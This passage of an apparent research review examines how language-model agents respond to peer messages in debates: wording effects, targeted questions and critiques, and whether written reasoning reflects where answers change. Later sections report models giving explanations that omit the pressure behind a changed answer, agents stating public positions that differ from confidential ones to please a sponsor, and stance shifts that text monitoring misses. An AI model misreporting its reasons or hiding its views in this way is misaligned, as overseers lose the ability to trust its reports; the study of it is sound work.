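movement = ½ × (probability after a strengthening sentence − probability after a weakening sentence)

The measure is zero if a model ignores the new sentences and negative if it tends to move the wrong way. In each of the 15 test set-ups, which included recent closed models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average movement was 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points in the expected direction. The "Someone said that" wording reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 set-ups and by 0.9 points for gpt-oss-120b, but increased it by 0.6 points for Qwen3.5-4B.

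A smaller movement is reasonable, since an unnamed person's statement is less certain than something one has learned. Jhang does not judge whether the models discounted the statement by the right amount, because the annotators gave only the direction in which answers should move. But in the seven set-ups of the original experiment and its first extension, the reported wording also made more individual answers move the wrong way. A stable average can therefore hide reversals on particular questions, just as an average realized weight can hide updates that move away from a peer.

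The answer format also affected the size of the movement. Jhang asked the models for either a single probability or five possible probabilities with weights, and then averaged the five. When asked for five, the models gave fewer answers at the extremes of the scale. The measured movement changed by between -13.7 and +0.5 points, depending on the model.

Hao and colleagues report similar results. They wrote three versions of the generic text that praises an answer without discussing the question. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 29.7% of cases after the first version, compared with 54.5% after a specific wrong argument. The figures were 39.4% and 61.1% for the second version, and 20.3% and 52.3% for the third. When Qwen3-Max rather than GPT-5.4 wrote the specific arguments, the figures were 32.6% for generic text and 45.2% for specific arguments. The specific argument had the larger effect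 in all four tests, by 12.6 to 32.0 percentage points. Each test used a separately selected set of cases, so some of this variation may come from the questions rather than the wording.

The wording of the topic can also matter. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), models simulated how participants changed their beliefs, starting from each person's initial view. The participants saw statements worded for or against a topic. This wording had no significant effect on how much they changed their beliefs, but it did affect the changes simulated by Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B on universal basic income, weight-loss drugs or both. In each case, the simulated change was less favorable to the topic when the statement was worded for it than when it was worded against it. A model used to predict how people respond to an argument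 could therefore be affected by phrasing that doesn't affect the people themselves.

On this evidence, a change of wording usually affects the size of a peer's influence more than its direction, meaning whether the average reader moves towards the peer's answer. That effect is often large enough to remain despite the variation from wording. Comparisons between two kinds of message are less secure, because the difference between them may be smaller than that variation. For example, "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" persuaded GPT-4.1 nano and the Llama models more often than a short comment on the flaw in their reasoning, but the other four models responded more to the comment. An experiment with only one version of each message can't show whether such a difference comes from the type of message or the particular sentence used.

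A change in wording that alters only the size of an effect can also reverse the conclusion when the result depends on a threshold. Dhayalkar's simulated Qwen2.5-7B groups ended with an average belief of 76.3% after neutral messages and 48.1% after confident ones. A system that treated anything above 50% as agreement would conclude that the groups agreed with the claim after neutral messages but not after confident ones.

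### Sampling several wordings

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a wrong peer makes a model abandon a right answer. The researcher writes five instructions that ask for another answer and uses each with and without a peer. The figures below are invented.

| Instruction | Answers abandoned without a peer | Answers abandoned with a wrong peer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer this question again." | 9% | 24% | +15 points |
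| "Answer the question once more." | 11% | 23% | +12 points |
| "What is your answer now?" | 18% | 16% | −2 points |
| "State your answer to the question." | 7% | 12% | +5 points |
| "Give your final answer." | 12% | 26% | +14 points |
| Average | 11.4% | 20.2% | +8.8 points |

A researcher who used only "What is your answer now?" would conclude that the peer had no harmful effect, while one who used only "Answer this question again" would report an effect of 15 points. The error could be even larger if the instructions with and without a peer were different. Using the fifth instruction with a peer and the fourth without one would give a difference of 19 points, more than twice the average.

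More questions would not solve this problem. If a researcher tests k wordings on n different questions each, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly:

variance = w² ÷ k + s² ÷ (k × n)

Here w is the standard deviation of the effect between wordings, and s is its standard deviation between questions. Asking more questions shrinks only the second term. The differences in the table have a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the wording caused all of that variation, an estimate based on one instruction would typically be off by about 7 points, however many questions the researcher asked. With five instructions the typical error would be about 3 points, and with twenty it would be less than 2.

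Even five wordings leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect in the table runs from about 0 to 18 points, so the researcher could not be confident that the peer did any harm. With twenty wordings and the same average and spread, the interval would run from about 5 to 12 points. A report should also give the result for each wording, because an average of 9 points could come from an effect of about that size under nearly every wording, or from a large effect under some wordings and none under others.

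The wordings must ask for the same thing. "Reconsider" should be a separate condition, because it may prompt a model to look for a mistake, and averaging it with "answer again" would hide that difference. Researchers should choose the wordings before they see the results, so that they can't keep only those that produce a large effect. The wordings should also differ in more than a few words. Testing twenty introductions to the same list of opinions would reveal little about how a model responds when those opinions appear in ordinary prose.

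## Whether questions and critiques make a model re-examine its assumptions

One model can send another a question or a critique of a step in its reasoning, instead of an argument for an answer. This might lead the second model to correct the assumption behind a wrong answer, but it can also change its answer and keep the assumption.

Suppose a bottle and a cork cost $1.10 together, and the bottle costs $1 more than the cork. A reader says that the cork costs 10 cents. It has assumed that the bottle costs $1, but a bottle that costs $1 more than a 10-cent cork costs $1.10, which makes the total $1.20. The correct price of the cork, c, satisfies:

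c + (c + $1.00) = $1.10, so c = $0.05

A peer could respond in at least three ways:

- "It is 5 cents" supplies the right answer but no reason for it. The reader can adopt the answer and still assume that the bottle costs $1.
- "Then what does the bottle cost?" supplies no answer but draws attention to the assumption. If the reader says $1, the bottle costs only 90 cents more than the cork. If it says $1.10, the total is too high. Both replies contradict the puzzle, though the reader may not notice.
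- "Please check again" supplies neither an answer nor a place to look. The reader might add 10 cents to $1, get the right total and keep its answer.

This example is hypothetical. The puzzle is a version of a well-known one, so many models have probably seen the answer in training. A second puzzle would help show what the reader had changed. If the pair costs $2.30 and the bottle costs $2 more, the cork costs 15 cents, but a reader that still makes the old assumption would answer 30 cents.

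### A general request to reconsider

"Please check again" could follow any answer, so it is a useful baseline that a specific question should beat. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a similar request without involving a peer model. They had models at various stages of reasoning training attempt each problem twice, adding the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." on the second attempt.

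The table shows the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The last two columns are calculated from the numbers of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

| Model | Accuracy before the cue | Accuracy with the cue | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
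| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The cue raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 6.0 percentage points and lowered Llama's by 4.2. The smallest model gained the most, but it was no more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. Its accuracy rose because two thirds of its first answers were wrong, so it had more of them to correct. GPT-4o also changed right and wrong answers at similar rates in Hao and colleagues' reflection control, so this pattern is not limited to very small models.

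The comparison between the two larger models is rough, because it uses 14,176 pairs of attempts for Qwen and 222,658 for Llama. The experiment also had no second attempt without the cue, so it can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of trying again. The benefit also depended on the task, with Qwen2.5-1.5B gaining less than half a point on cryptic crossword clues.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then tried three other wordings on Qwen2.5-1.5B. One began "Hold on, this reasoning might be wrong", another "Actually, this approach doesn't look correct", and the third "Wait, something is not right". For each, they measured how the chance of a right answer after the cue depended on the model's uncertainty in its first attempt. An increase of one standard deviation in uncertainty multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 respectively, after an adjustment for the problem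 and for whether the first answer was right.

The three wordings therefore had similar effects in this respect, but these figures don't measure how much each one improved accuracy. All three also suggest that the first attempt contains a mistake, so a neutral request might not have the same effect.

A general instruction can also lead a model to change parts of an answer that were sound. *Knowing When to Critique* (2025) proposes having a separate agent read the finished answer and intervene only where it finds a problem. In two worked examples, this agent flagged an unsupported premise and a careless use of an average, and left the other steps alone. The paper argues that including the same criticism in the original prompt would have led the model to rewrite correct steps too.

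### Advice about a particular answer

In an ordinary debate, no agent is assigned to find mistakes in a particular response. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds that task in a procedure called TrueMAD. Before each revision, every agent reads each peer's response and writes advice for that peer. The agent can support the response, rebut a step, improve an incomplete argument or ask a question. The recipient then revises its answer with the advice and all the agents' responses in its context.

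The main experiment ran four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B for five rounds, with the agents answering independently in the first. With four agents, each revision requires 12 pieces of advice, so TrueMAD uses much more computation than ordinary debate. Bao and colleagues therefore added two controls with the same number of extra calls to the model. In one, the model wrote general notes about the group's answers, which the software distributed at random. In the other, each agent wrote three critiques of its own answer. In a third control, which had no extra calls, they only told the agents to evaluate one another's answers and offer support, counterarguments or questions.

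The table shows the agents' average accuracy in the final round. AIME is a set of 90 competition mathematics problems.

| Procedure | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 29.8% | 54.1% | 77.9% |
| Instruction to evaluate peers | 30.4% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| General notes | 31.5% | 56.4% | 77.1% |
| Critiques of own answer | 33.3% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| Targeted advice | 35.4% | 58.0% | 79.3% |

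Targeted advice beat ordinary debate by an average of 3.6 points. It beat general notes by 2.6 points and self-critique by 3.2, although both made the same number of calls as targeted advice, so most of the gain remained when the number of calls was equal. But these are averages of only three runs, and some results varied by more than two points between runs. The agents also produced new first answers for each procedure, so some groups may have started with better answers. Bao and colleagues call the comparison with general notes and self-critique supporting rather than definitive evidence.

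The advice helped most consistently on questions where at most one of the four agents started with the right answer. On those questions, final accuracy rose from 7.6% to 14.7% on AIME, from 9.8% to 17.2% on GPQA-Diamond and from 6.6% to 15.7% on TruthfulQA. The advice made little difference when at least three agents started with the right answer.

Bao and colleagues also measured how often a round in which one agent was right led to a round in which at least two were. On AIME, this happened 25.0% of the time in ordinary debate and 55.0% with targeted advice. The increases on the other two datasets were smaller, and on TruthfulQA the simple instruction to evaluate peers did better than the advice (34.3% against 25.0%). Still, the AIME result is encouraging, because in Hao and colleagues' debates GPT-4o was no more likely to be persuaded by a lone right peer when it could read that peer's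 reasoning.

The experiment does not separate the effect of questions from that of direct advice, because an adviser that knew the right answer could state it and explain the derivation instead of asking a question that left the recipient to find the mistake. The results are evidence for the effect of messages that address a particular response, not of questions specifically.

### Agents that ask questions

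In *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025), three small models debated how to respond to prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of requests for harmful content. After each round, GPT-4o-mini, in the role of questioner, asked them to justify their assumptions, give evidence or clarify their reasoning. Its instructions prohibited it from supplying safer answers.

The researchers tested two groups of models. The first contained Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini. The second contained Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the share of responses that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. Except for the single answers, the figures cover all three rounds, including the first responses.

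| Procedure | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Revision alone | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| Ordinary debate | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| One critic and one supporter | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% |

The questioner lowered the share of unsafe responses by 7.8 points in the first group and 5.8 in the second, compared with ordinary debate. Extra computation probably doesn't explain this, because the questions added only about 11% more tokens. Independent sampling did not help either. About 43% of the second group's responses were unsafe on average, whether each model wrote three or five separate responses.

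A bigger problem is that GPT-4o-mini, which asked the questions, was not one of the debaters, and its questions may have helped because it was better at recognising harmful content. Asad and colleagues tried to rule this out by replacing it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Over three rounds, the unsafe share then fell from 34.2% to 9.4% for Gemma and from 41.6% to 14.9% for Qwen, but only from 66.8% to 57.9% for the DeepSeek-trained model.

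These drops do not show what the weaker model's questions added, because debate without a questioner also makes responses safer. The main results can't serve as the comparison because the DeepSeek-trained model started from a much lower rate there (44.8% for single answers). A better control would have GPT-4o-mini comment on the responses without asking questions.

Even if questions make responses safer, the models may not have re-examined their assumptions. A request to justify a harmful answer also signals that the answer may be unacceptable, and a model can respond to that signal by refusing. Questions sometimes made responses less safe. Some models began with short, cautious responses and gave unsafe ones later, as they addressed other agents' questions and arguments.

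*MotivGraph-SoIQ* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used questions to improve research ideas. One agent proposed an idea using a graph that links research problems to difficulties and solutions in published papers. A mentor agent then asked how the idea was new, how it could work in practice and why the method should be effective, but could not suggest solutions. In the comparison condition, the first agent revised its idea alone.

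With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, an automated reviewer gave ideas developed with the mentor 8.39 for novelty and those developed without it 7.45. The scores for the experimental plan were 8.64 and 7.76, and those for motivation were 8.70 and 8.08. Human reviewers also rated the ideas developed with the mentor higher, by 0.75 points for novelty, 1.20 for the experimental plan and 1.00 for motivation.

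However, the mentor's advantage depended on the graph. When Lei and colleagues removed the graph from both conditions, the mentor raised the automated scores by only 0.17 to 0.29 points. In the human ratings, it raised the score for the experimental plan by 0.45 points, barely changed novelty and lowered motivation by 0.20. One possible reason is that the graph introduces unusual combinations of ideas, which need more correction. If so, the mentor's questions are more useful with the graph because they repair a problem that the graph creates.

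The comparison did not match the amount of computation. The mentor also decided at the end which ideas the system kept, so some of the improvement could come from selection rather than revision. Because the scores measure the quality of the final idea, they can't show whether a question exposed a false assumption or just prompted the agent to add more detail.

*FOR-Prompting* (2025) separates roles more strictly for general reasoning tasks. One agent may only ask questions, and another alone writes and revises the answer. Unlike the advisers in TrueMAD, the questioner cannot supply a competing solution. The method still needs a comparison with equally long messages that contain no relevant question.

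### Changes in the reasoning itself

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model has changed its assumptions, especially when there are only two possible answers. In *CRAwDAD* (2026), Vamosi and Forkert had two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models debate 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered, and the other looked for flaws in its reasoning. If they disagreed, they exchanged up to two more responses. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

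A model that abandons a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question arrives at the right one whether or not it has found its mistake. The DeepSeek-trained model also often gave its opponent little to examine. Almost 23% of its debate responses were 100 characters or shorter, and some said only "yes" or "no". The experiment also did not control for the extra computation. But each question comes with a formal diagram of its causes and effects, and the prompt asked the first model to write out its own version of the diagram. Researchers could use the same questions to check whether a critique corrected the diagram as well as the answer.

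d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did score changes in reasoning directly, although without peers. GPT-4o read the models' chains of thought and marked those in which the model changed its approach. A word such as "wait" was not enough. The model also had to reject an earlier claim, switch methods or resolve a contradiction.

Such changes of approach appeared in 6.3% of the chains of thought, usually alongside wrong answers. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B was right 28.2% of the time when it changed its approach and 66.1% of the time when it did not. Much of this gap arises because models change their approach more often on hard problems. But even among answers to the same problem, accuracy was about 8 points lower when the model changed its approach, so a visible change in reasoning is not evidence that the reasoning has improved.

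Such a change can also be hard to identify. When six volunteers labelled 20 chains of thought, pairs of volunteers agreed only 70% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with the volunteers' majority view in 90% of cases, but 20 examples are too few to establish how reliable the model is.

Bao and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rate debate replies from 1 to 10 on how precisely they identified and explained a specific error. On TruthfulQA, the average was 3.84 in ordinary debate, 4.99 when models were told to evaluate their peers, and 5.42 with targeted advice. Yet telling models to evaluate their peers raised accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so models can apparently write more specific criticism without giving better answers. The ratings also don't show whether the reasoning a model writes is what actually changed its answer.

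*The Consistency Illusion* uses a different method to compare agents that agree on a medical answer. It divides each agent's response into steps, then checks how similar the steps are and whether any contradict each other. Some agents reached the correct answer through medically incompatible reasoning. The method could also compare one agent's reasoning before and after a question.

### A direct test of changed assumptions

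None of these experiments measures whether a peer's question changed a particular assumption. A direct test would need problems with a known, tempting mistake, and saved responses in which a model had made it. Every condition would continue from the same saved response, which would avoid the differences in first answers that weaken the TrueMAD comparison. For the bottle and cork, the conditions might be:

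| Peer's message | What it adds |
|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to answer again | A second attempt |
| "Please check again." | A hint that something may be wrong |
| "What is the bottle made of?" | A question that does not bear on the mistake |
| "Then what does the bottle cost?" | A question about the mistaken assumption |
| "The bottle would cost $1.10, so the total would be $1.20." | A statement of the contradiction |
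| "It is 5 cents." | The right answer without a reason |

All the conditions should end with the same instruction to answer again, and the reader should have the same token limit in each. The messages should also be of similar length, which is easier to arrange with longer problems. Comparing the two questions would show whether relevance matters. Comparing the relevant question with the statement would show whether the reader benefits from having to find the contradiction itself.

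Measuring the reader's assumption is harder because asking what the bottle costs is itself one of the interventions, so the researchers would have to record the final answer before asking. They could also give new puzzles to separate copies of the reader, each with the same conversation in its context. In one puzzle, the total could still be $1.10, but with the bottle costing ten times as much as the cork. The cork would then cost 10 cents, so a reader that had learned only to reject that answer, or to halve it, would fail.

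The test should also include saved responses with sound assumptions. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites working code and breaks three tests after a user complains without identifying a case where the code fails. If a question led models to abandon sound assumptions as often as false ones, they would be responding to it mainly as a sign of disapproval.

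## Whether the written reflection is where the change happens

A peer's message may make the new answer the most likely one before the reader writes anything, so the reader's written reasoning may not show how its answer changed, even if it appears to.

### Forcing an answer before the reasoning

Batra and colleagues tested this by forcing agents to answer before they wrote anything. They first ran their three-agent debates to the end and picked out every response in which an agent changed its answer. Suppose an agent had answered B, read two arguments for C, written four paragraphs and ended with C. The researchers returned to the point just after the agent had read the arguments. They added the opening of the final-answer line, which forces the model to name an option at once, and recorded the most probable option. If it was C, the forced answer matched the later one. They did the same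 for changed answers in the reflection control.

The table shows how often the forced answer matched. The last column uses only questions with flips in both conditions, so a different mix of questions can't explain a difference between the conditions there.

| Model | Flips in debate | Flips in the reflection control | Average difference on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 40.9 points |
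| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 15.6 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 35.9 points |

The low rates in the control are expected, because without a peer, the main answer in the context is the agent's own earlier one, and a model that must answer at once will usually repeat it. Most of the control's flips therefore emerge during the writing. In a debate, the peers' messages often change the most likely answer before the writing starts. But the forced answer still differed from the final one in about a third of Qwen's debate flips and about half of Llama's and Gemma's, so the reasoning or chance changed the answer in those cases.

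The researchers also forced answers partway through the reasoning and at its end. The answer forced at the end matched the written answer in 94.1% of debate flips for Qwen, 97.0% for Gemma and 86.8% for Llama. These rates are below 100% partly because the software picks the tokens of a written answer with some randomness, while the forced answer is always the most probable option.

When agents kept their answer, the forced answer matched it 97% to 99% of the time, so the method doesn't simply favour switching. However, this sample includes agents whose peers agreed with them, so it can't show how often an agent first favours a disagreeing peer's answer and then reasons its way back to its own.

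Two further controls on Qwen replaced the missing reasoning with other text. One used neutral filler of the same length ("Let me work through this carefully", repeated). The other used the model's own reasoning about a different question in the same subject area.

| Text before the forced answer | Debate | Reflection control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 22.3% | 43.1 points |
| Neutral filler | 62.9% | 15.6% | 47.3 points |
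| Reasoning about another question | 52.6% | 48.0% | 4.6 points |

The filler hardly changed the debate rate, so the number of tokens before the answer matters little. Unrelated reasoning closed the gap between debate and control, but mostly by raising the control's rate, which rose 25.7 points while the debate rate fell 12.8. Batra and colleagues conclude that unrelated reasoning largely removes the effect, yet more than half of the debate flips still had a matching forced answer after text about another question. The unrelated text may make the agent less likely to repeat its earlier answer. Many of the benchmark's questions have only two options, and on those any change from the earlier answer counts as a match.

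### Justifying a decision or following an argument

Batra and colleagues suggest that in many debate turns the written reasoning elaborates a decision the model has already made, which would make it a justification. Another possibility is that the peer's argument convinced the model as it read. A model does a lot of computation on every token it reads, so it could follow an argument without writing anything. Similarly, a person who sees that a proof works has changed their mind before explaining why.

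The timing experiment can't distinguish between these interpretations, because both predict that the model will favour the new answer before it writes. A peer's reasoning shifts the adoption margin more than its bare answer does, which fits the second interpretation, but longer messages and repeated answers could produce the same result. A better test would repeat the timing experiment with bare answers, sound arguments and flawed arguments of equal length. If models settled on the new answer equally often in all three cases, the arguments would not be causing the change. If they settled on it more often after sound arguments than after flawed ones, they would have to be assessing the arguments before writing.

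Experiments on models working alone show that they can write reasoning to fit a choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted from a model's internal activity whether it would call a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to favour the other choice, behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often rationalised the new choice in its written reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports similar results for answers to questions. Models steered towards wrong answers sometimes invented false premises and sometimes drew conclusions that didn't follow. These interventions don't show how often models write reasoning to justify a choice when nobody interferes.

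When a model makes its decision also depends on the task. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracks the model's predicted answer as it reasons through hard benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and the AIME 2026 mathematics problems. The answer often switched, but the last switch usually came well before the reasoning ended. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, the decision formed late in the reasoning.

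The strongest evidence that writing matters comes from tests in which a user or an authority pressures the model. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions with and without a suggested wrong answer. They either let the models reason first or made them answer directly. The table shows how often models that had been right without the suggestion adopted a wrong answer attributed to a Stanford professor.

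| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Asking for reasoning reduced adoption of the suggested answer in five models and increased it in Claude, which suggests that reasoning does more than justify a decision already made. However, some of the reduction may have occurred before the models wrote anything. In three open models, the internal activity at the first output token already leaned less towards the suggested answer when the prompt asked for reasoning. The lean then shifted further as the models wrote.

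The written reasoning was a poor guide to these shifts. When a model moved away from the suggested answer, its reasoning rarely contained an explicit correction, so a researcher who looked only for a sentence such as "the professor is wrong" would miss most of the cases in which reasoning helped. When a model moved towards the suggested answer, its reasoning often contained contradictions, calculation errors or one-sided arguments.

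### Blocking the path from the message to the answer

At each attention layer, the model gives every visible token a score s for its relevance to the current one, and converts the scores into weights:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) ÷ sum of exp(s) over all visible tokens

The model then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. Setting the first token's score to minus infinity reduces its weight to zero and raises the other two to 73% and 27%. Batra and colleagues blocked a peer's message this way. The words remained in the prompt, but later tokens could no longer draw on them through attention.

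They used cases in which at least one peer disagreed with the reader and all the disagreeing peers gave the same answer. They then compared the effect of the block on the adoption margin m with the effect of replacing the messages with neutral filler:

share removed = (m unblocked − m blocked) ÷ (m unblocked − m with filler)

Blocking every later token from attending to the messages, at every attention layer, removed 132% of the effect in Llama, 117% in Gemma and 80% in Qwen. A share above 100% means that blocking the messages lowered the margin more than replacing them with filler did. Batra and colleagues treat this as removing the whole effect. The excess also suggests that blocking does something besides hiding the message, perhaps because filler still receives some attention and blocked tokens receive none.

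Only 8 of Qwen's 32 layers use this kind of attention. The other 24, called recurrent layers, keep a running summary that probably carries the remaining 20% of the effect. A second experiment is consistent with this. The researchers copied the internal activity at the words describing a peer's strong track record into a run where the record was poor. At layer 12, this transferred 24% of the record's effect in Qwen but only 3% in Llama, where later tokens had apparently already picked up the information. With only three models, other differences between them could also matter.

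Blocking an equally long part of the reader's own earlier response increased the peers' effect by 14% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma, so hiding part of the prompt does not by itself explain the result.

Blocking the peers' messages only from the token where the model chooses its option removed roughly 20% to 30% of the effect. Most of the influence therefore reaches that token through the text in between, such as the model's own earlier response. The model could compare the two arguments as it processes that text, before it writes anything. But a copied answer letter could take the same path, so the experiment can't show that the model compares the arguments.

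*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) traces the effect of peer pressure to layers 14 to 18, where attention dominates. Batra and colleagues found that blocking a single layer at the answer position made almost no difference. The results may be compatible, because the two studies used different interventions and information blocked at one layer can still arrive through others.

### Explanations that leave out the pressure

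After six repeated assertions had led models to abandon right answers, Hu and Qu asked the models why they had changed their answers. The models had given only an option letter, so they wrote their explanations after the decision. GPT-4o-mini sorted 3,578 explanations into four categories.

| Explanation | No source | Numbered people | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons about the question itself | 95.0% | 86.3% | 76.4% |
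| Appeal to people or consensus | 2.9% | 12.1% | 22.5% |
| Acknowledges reconsidering | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Repeats the answer without a reason | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

When the assertions had no source, almost every explanation gave reasons about the question and left out the text that had changed the answer. A few referred to people or a consensus, although the prompt mentioned neither. Hu and Qu label all such appeals as invented, including those in the other two columns. But the prompts for those columns did mention people or experts, so some of these explanations may have been accurate. Even if all of them were, more than three quarters of the explanations after pressure from an expert panel didn't mention the experts.

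An explanation about the question can be true, since the assertion may have drawn the model's attention to a real reason for the other option. But the model had been right before the assertions and wrong afterwards, and the assertions contained no reasons. GPT-4o-mini's classification of the explanations is also imperfect. In a check of 60, it agreed moderately well with a human (Cohen's kappa was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

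### Changes of stance that agents don't state

Agents also write messages to one another without being asked to explain a change. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) compares such messages with a separate measure of each agent's stance. In simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents, one or two persuaders argued about policy statements for ten rounds, while the other agents could post, comment, like or do nothing. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

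After each round, a probe asked every agent except the persuaders how far it agreed with the statement, on a seven-point scale. The researchers combined the probabilities p₁ to p₇ of the seven options into a score from 0 to 1:

b = [0 × p₁ + 1 × p₂ + 2 × p₃ + … + 6 × p₇] ÷ 6

An agent equally likely to answer "neutral" or "lean to agree" scores 0.58. With one persuader, 53.4% of GPT-4o agents moved at least 0.10 towards that persuader and finished on the same side. Yet agents stated a reversal of view in only 0.18% of their messages and a hardening in 0.11%, while they expressed a softening in 12.4%. But in the second and third rounds, 94% of their messages used a type of appeal that a persuader had used earlier.

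The paper concludes that monitoring the text alone would miss important shifts. This is probably right, but the two kinds of figures are not directly comparable, because one counts agents whose views changed over ten rounds and the other counts messages that state a change. Suppose every agent writes ten messages, and half of the agents change their view and mention it once. Only 5% of messages would then state a change, even though every change was stated. The rates for reversals and hardening are far below 5%, but the rate for softening is above it. A fairer comparison would check whether each agent whose score moved said so in any of its messages.

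Persuasion also explains only part of the movement in scores. The researchers assigned each agent's starting stance based on its position in the network, regardless of what the underlying model would have answered by itself. When two persuaders argued on opposite sides, average scores ended close to the answer the model gave without any social context. Some agents may therefore have drifted back towards that answer. Running an identical network without persuaders would measure this drift.

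### Agreement that exists only in the text

Text can also make a peer look more persuasive than it was. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents discussed a promotion, a political endorsement or a manuscript submission. On each turn, an agent gave one public reply and one that the prompt described as confidential. In some runs, one agent had a reason to stay on good terms with the other, such as a debt to a sponsor.

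Across ten models, that agent's public and confidential positions differed in 39.9% of turns, compared with 2.8% when the prompt added no such reason. The rate was about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One agent wrote confidentially that it had "publicly aligned with the committee" to honour a sponsor's influence, although it still found the evidence insufficient. The promise of confidentiality alone can't explain the difference, because the 2.8% comes from runs with the same promise. But Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues warn against treating the confidential reply as what the model really believes. It is another output, and a model playing a junior colleague may write what such a character would say in confidence.

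Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked at internal activity instead. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. An agent first answered Madrid, and then three scripted peers answered Rome. None of them mentioned Spain or Italy. Ni and Zou used a tool that translates activity inside the network into words the model is poised to produce, and checked whether "Spain" ranked in the top 100 of at least 128,000 tokens. They subtracted the rate at which an unrelated control, such as another country, ranked that high.

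The table shows the results for agents that adopted the peers' wrong answer. In the second version, the prompt replaced the agent's earlier answer with "(answer submitted)".

| Model | Original premise detected, earlier answer visible | Original premise detected, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85 points above control | 43 points above control |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22 points | 29 points |
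| Gemma-4-E4B | 24 points | 37 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 points | 25 points |

The original premise was therefore often still present when the agent stated the majority's answer, and the agent had not simply copied it from its earlier reply. Ni and Zou call this silent dissent, by which they mean that the model represents the premise, not that it believes it. The question leads to Spain whatever the agent answers, so the model may compute Spain automatically. In three of the models, the agents that gave in also represented the premise behind the peers' answer. When Ni and Zou strengthened the activity for the original premise, agents returned to their first answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma. The premise could still affect the answer in some models, but in others it may only have remained from processing the question.

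### Whether the probe changes the answer

All these methods require a second response from the model, or a reading of its internal activity, at a point where it would normally have continued, and this measurement can affect the result. GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers in the reflection control of Hao and colleagues, so a second question can produce a different answer without any hidden change of stance.

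Batra and colleagues forced answers in a copy of the context, so the probe could not alter what the agent had already written. But the agent had to answer immediately, which is a different task from reasoning first. On policy questions and moral trade-offs, Qwen's forced answers in debate changed 15 to 20 points more often than its written ones. Much of this gap probably comes from answering without reasoning, rather than from influence that the text conceals, because the forced answers changed up to 19 points less often in debate than without peers.

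The probe in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* is more intrusive. Its instructions invite a change by telling the agent that it can update its beliefs "based on compelling arguments and new information". The prompt also describes the agent's current stance with a label based on its score. In runs with two persuaders, a rise from 0.56 to 0.58 would change the label from no strong opinion to starting to lean towards agreement. The next probe would include the new label, which could push the score higher even if no further post had any effect. The researchers could avoid this by keeping the probe's results out of the agent's prompt.

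Small differences in what a probe includes can greatly change its results. When Ni and Zou hid Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer, the share of agents that gave in to their peers rose from 8% to 89%. A probe that left out the earlier answer would therefore make this model seem far easier to influence than it is in an ordinary debate. The rise also means that the two columns of Ni and Zou's results for this model cover different agents, so the fall from 85 to 43 points may come partly from the questions on which agents gave in.

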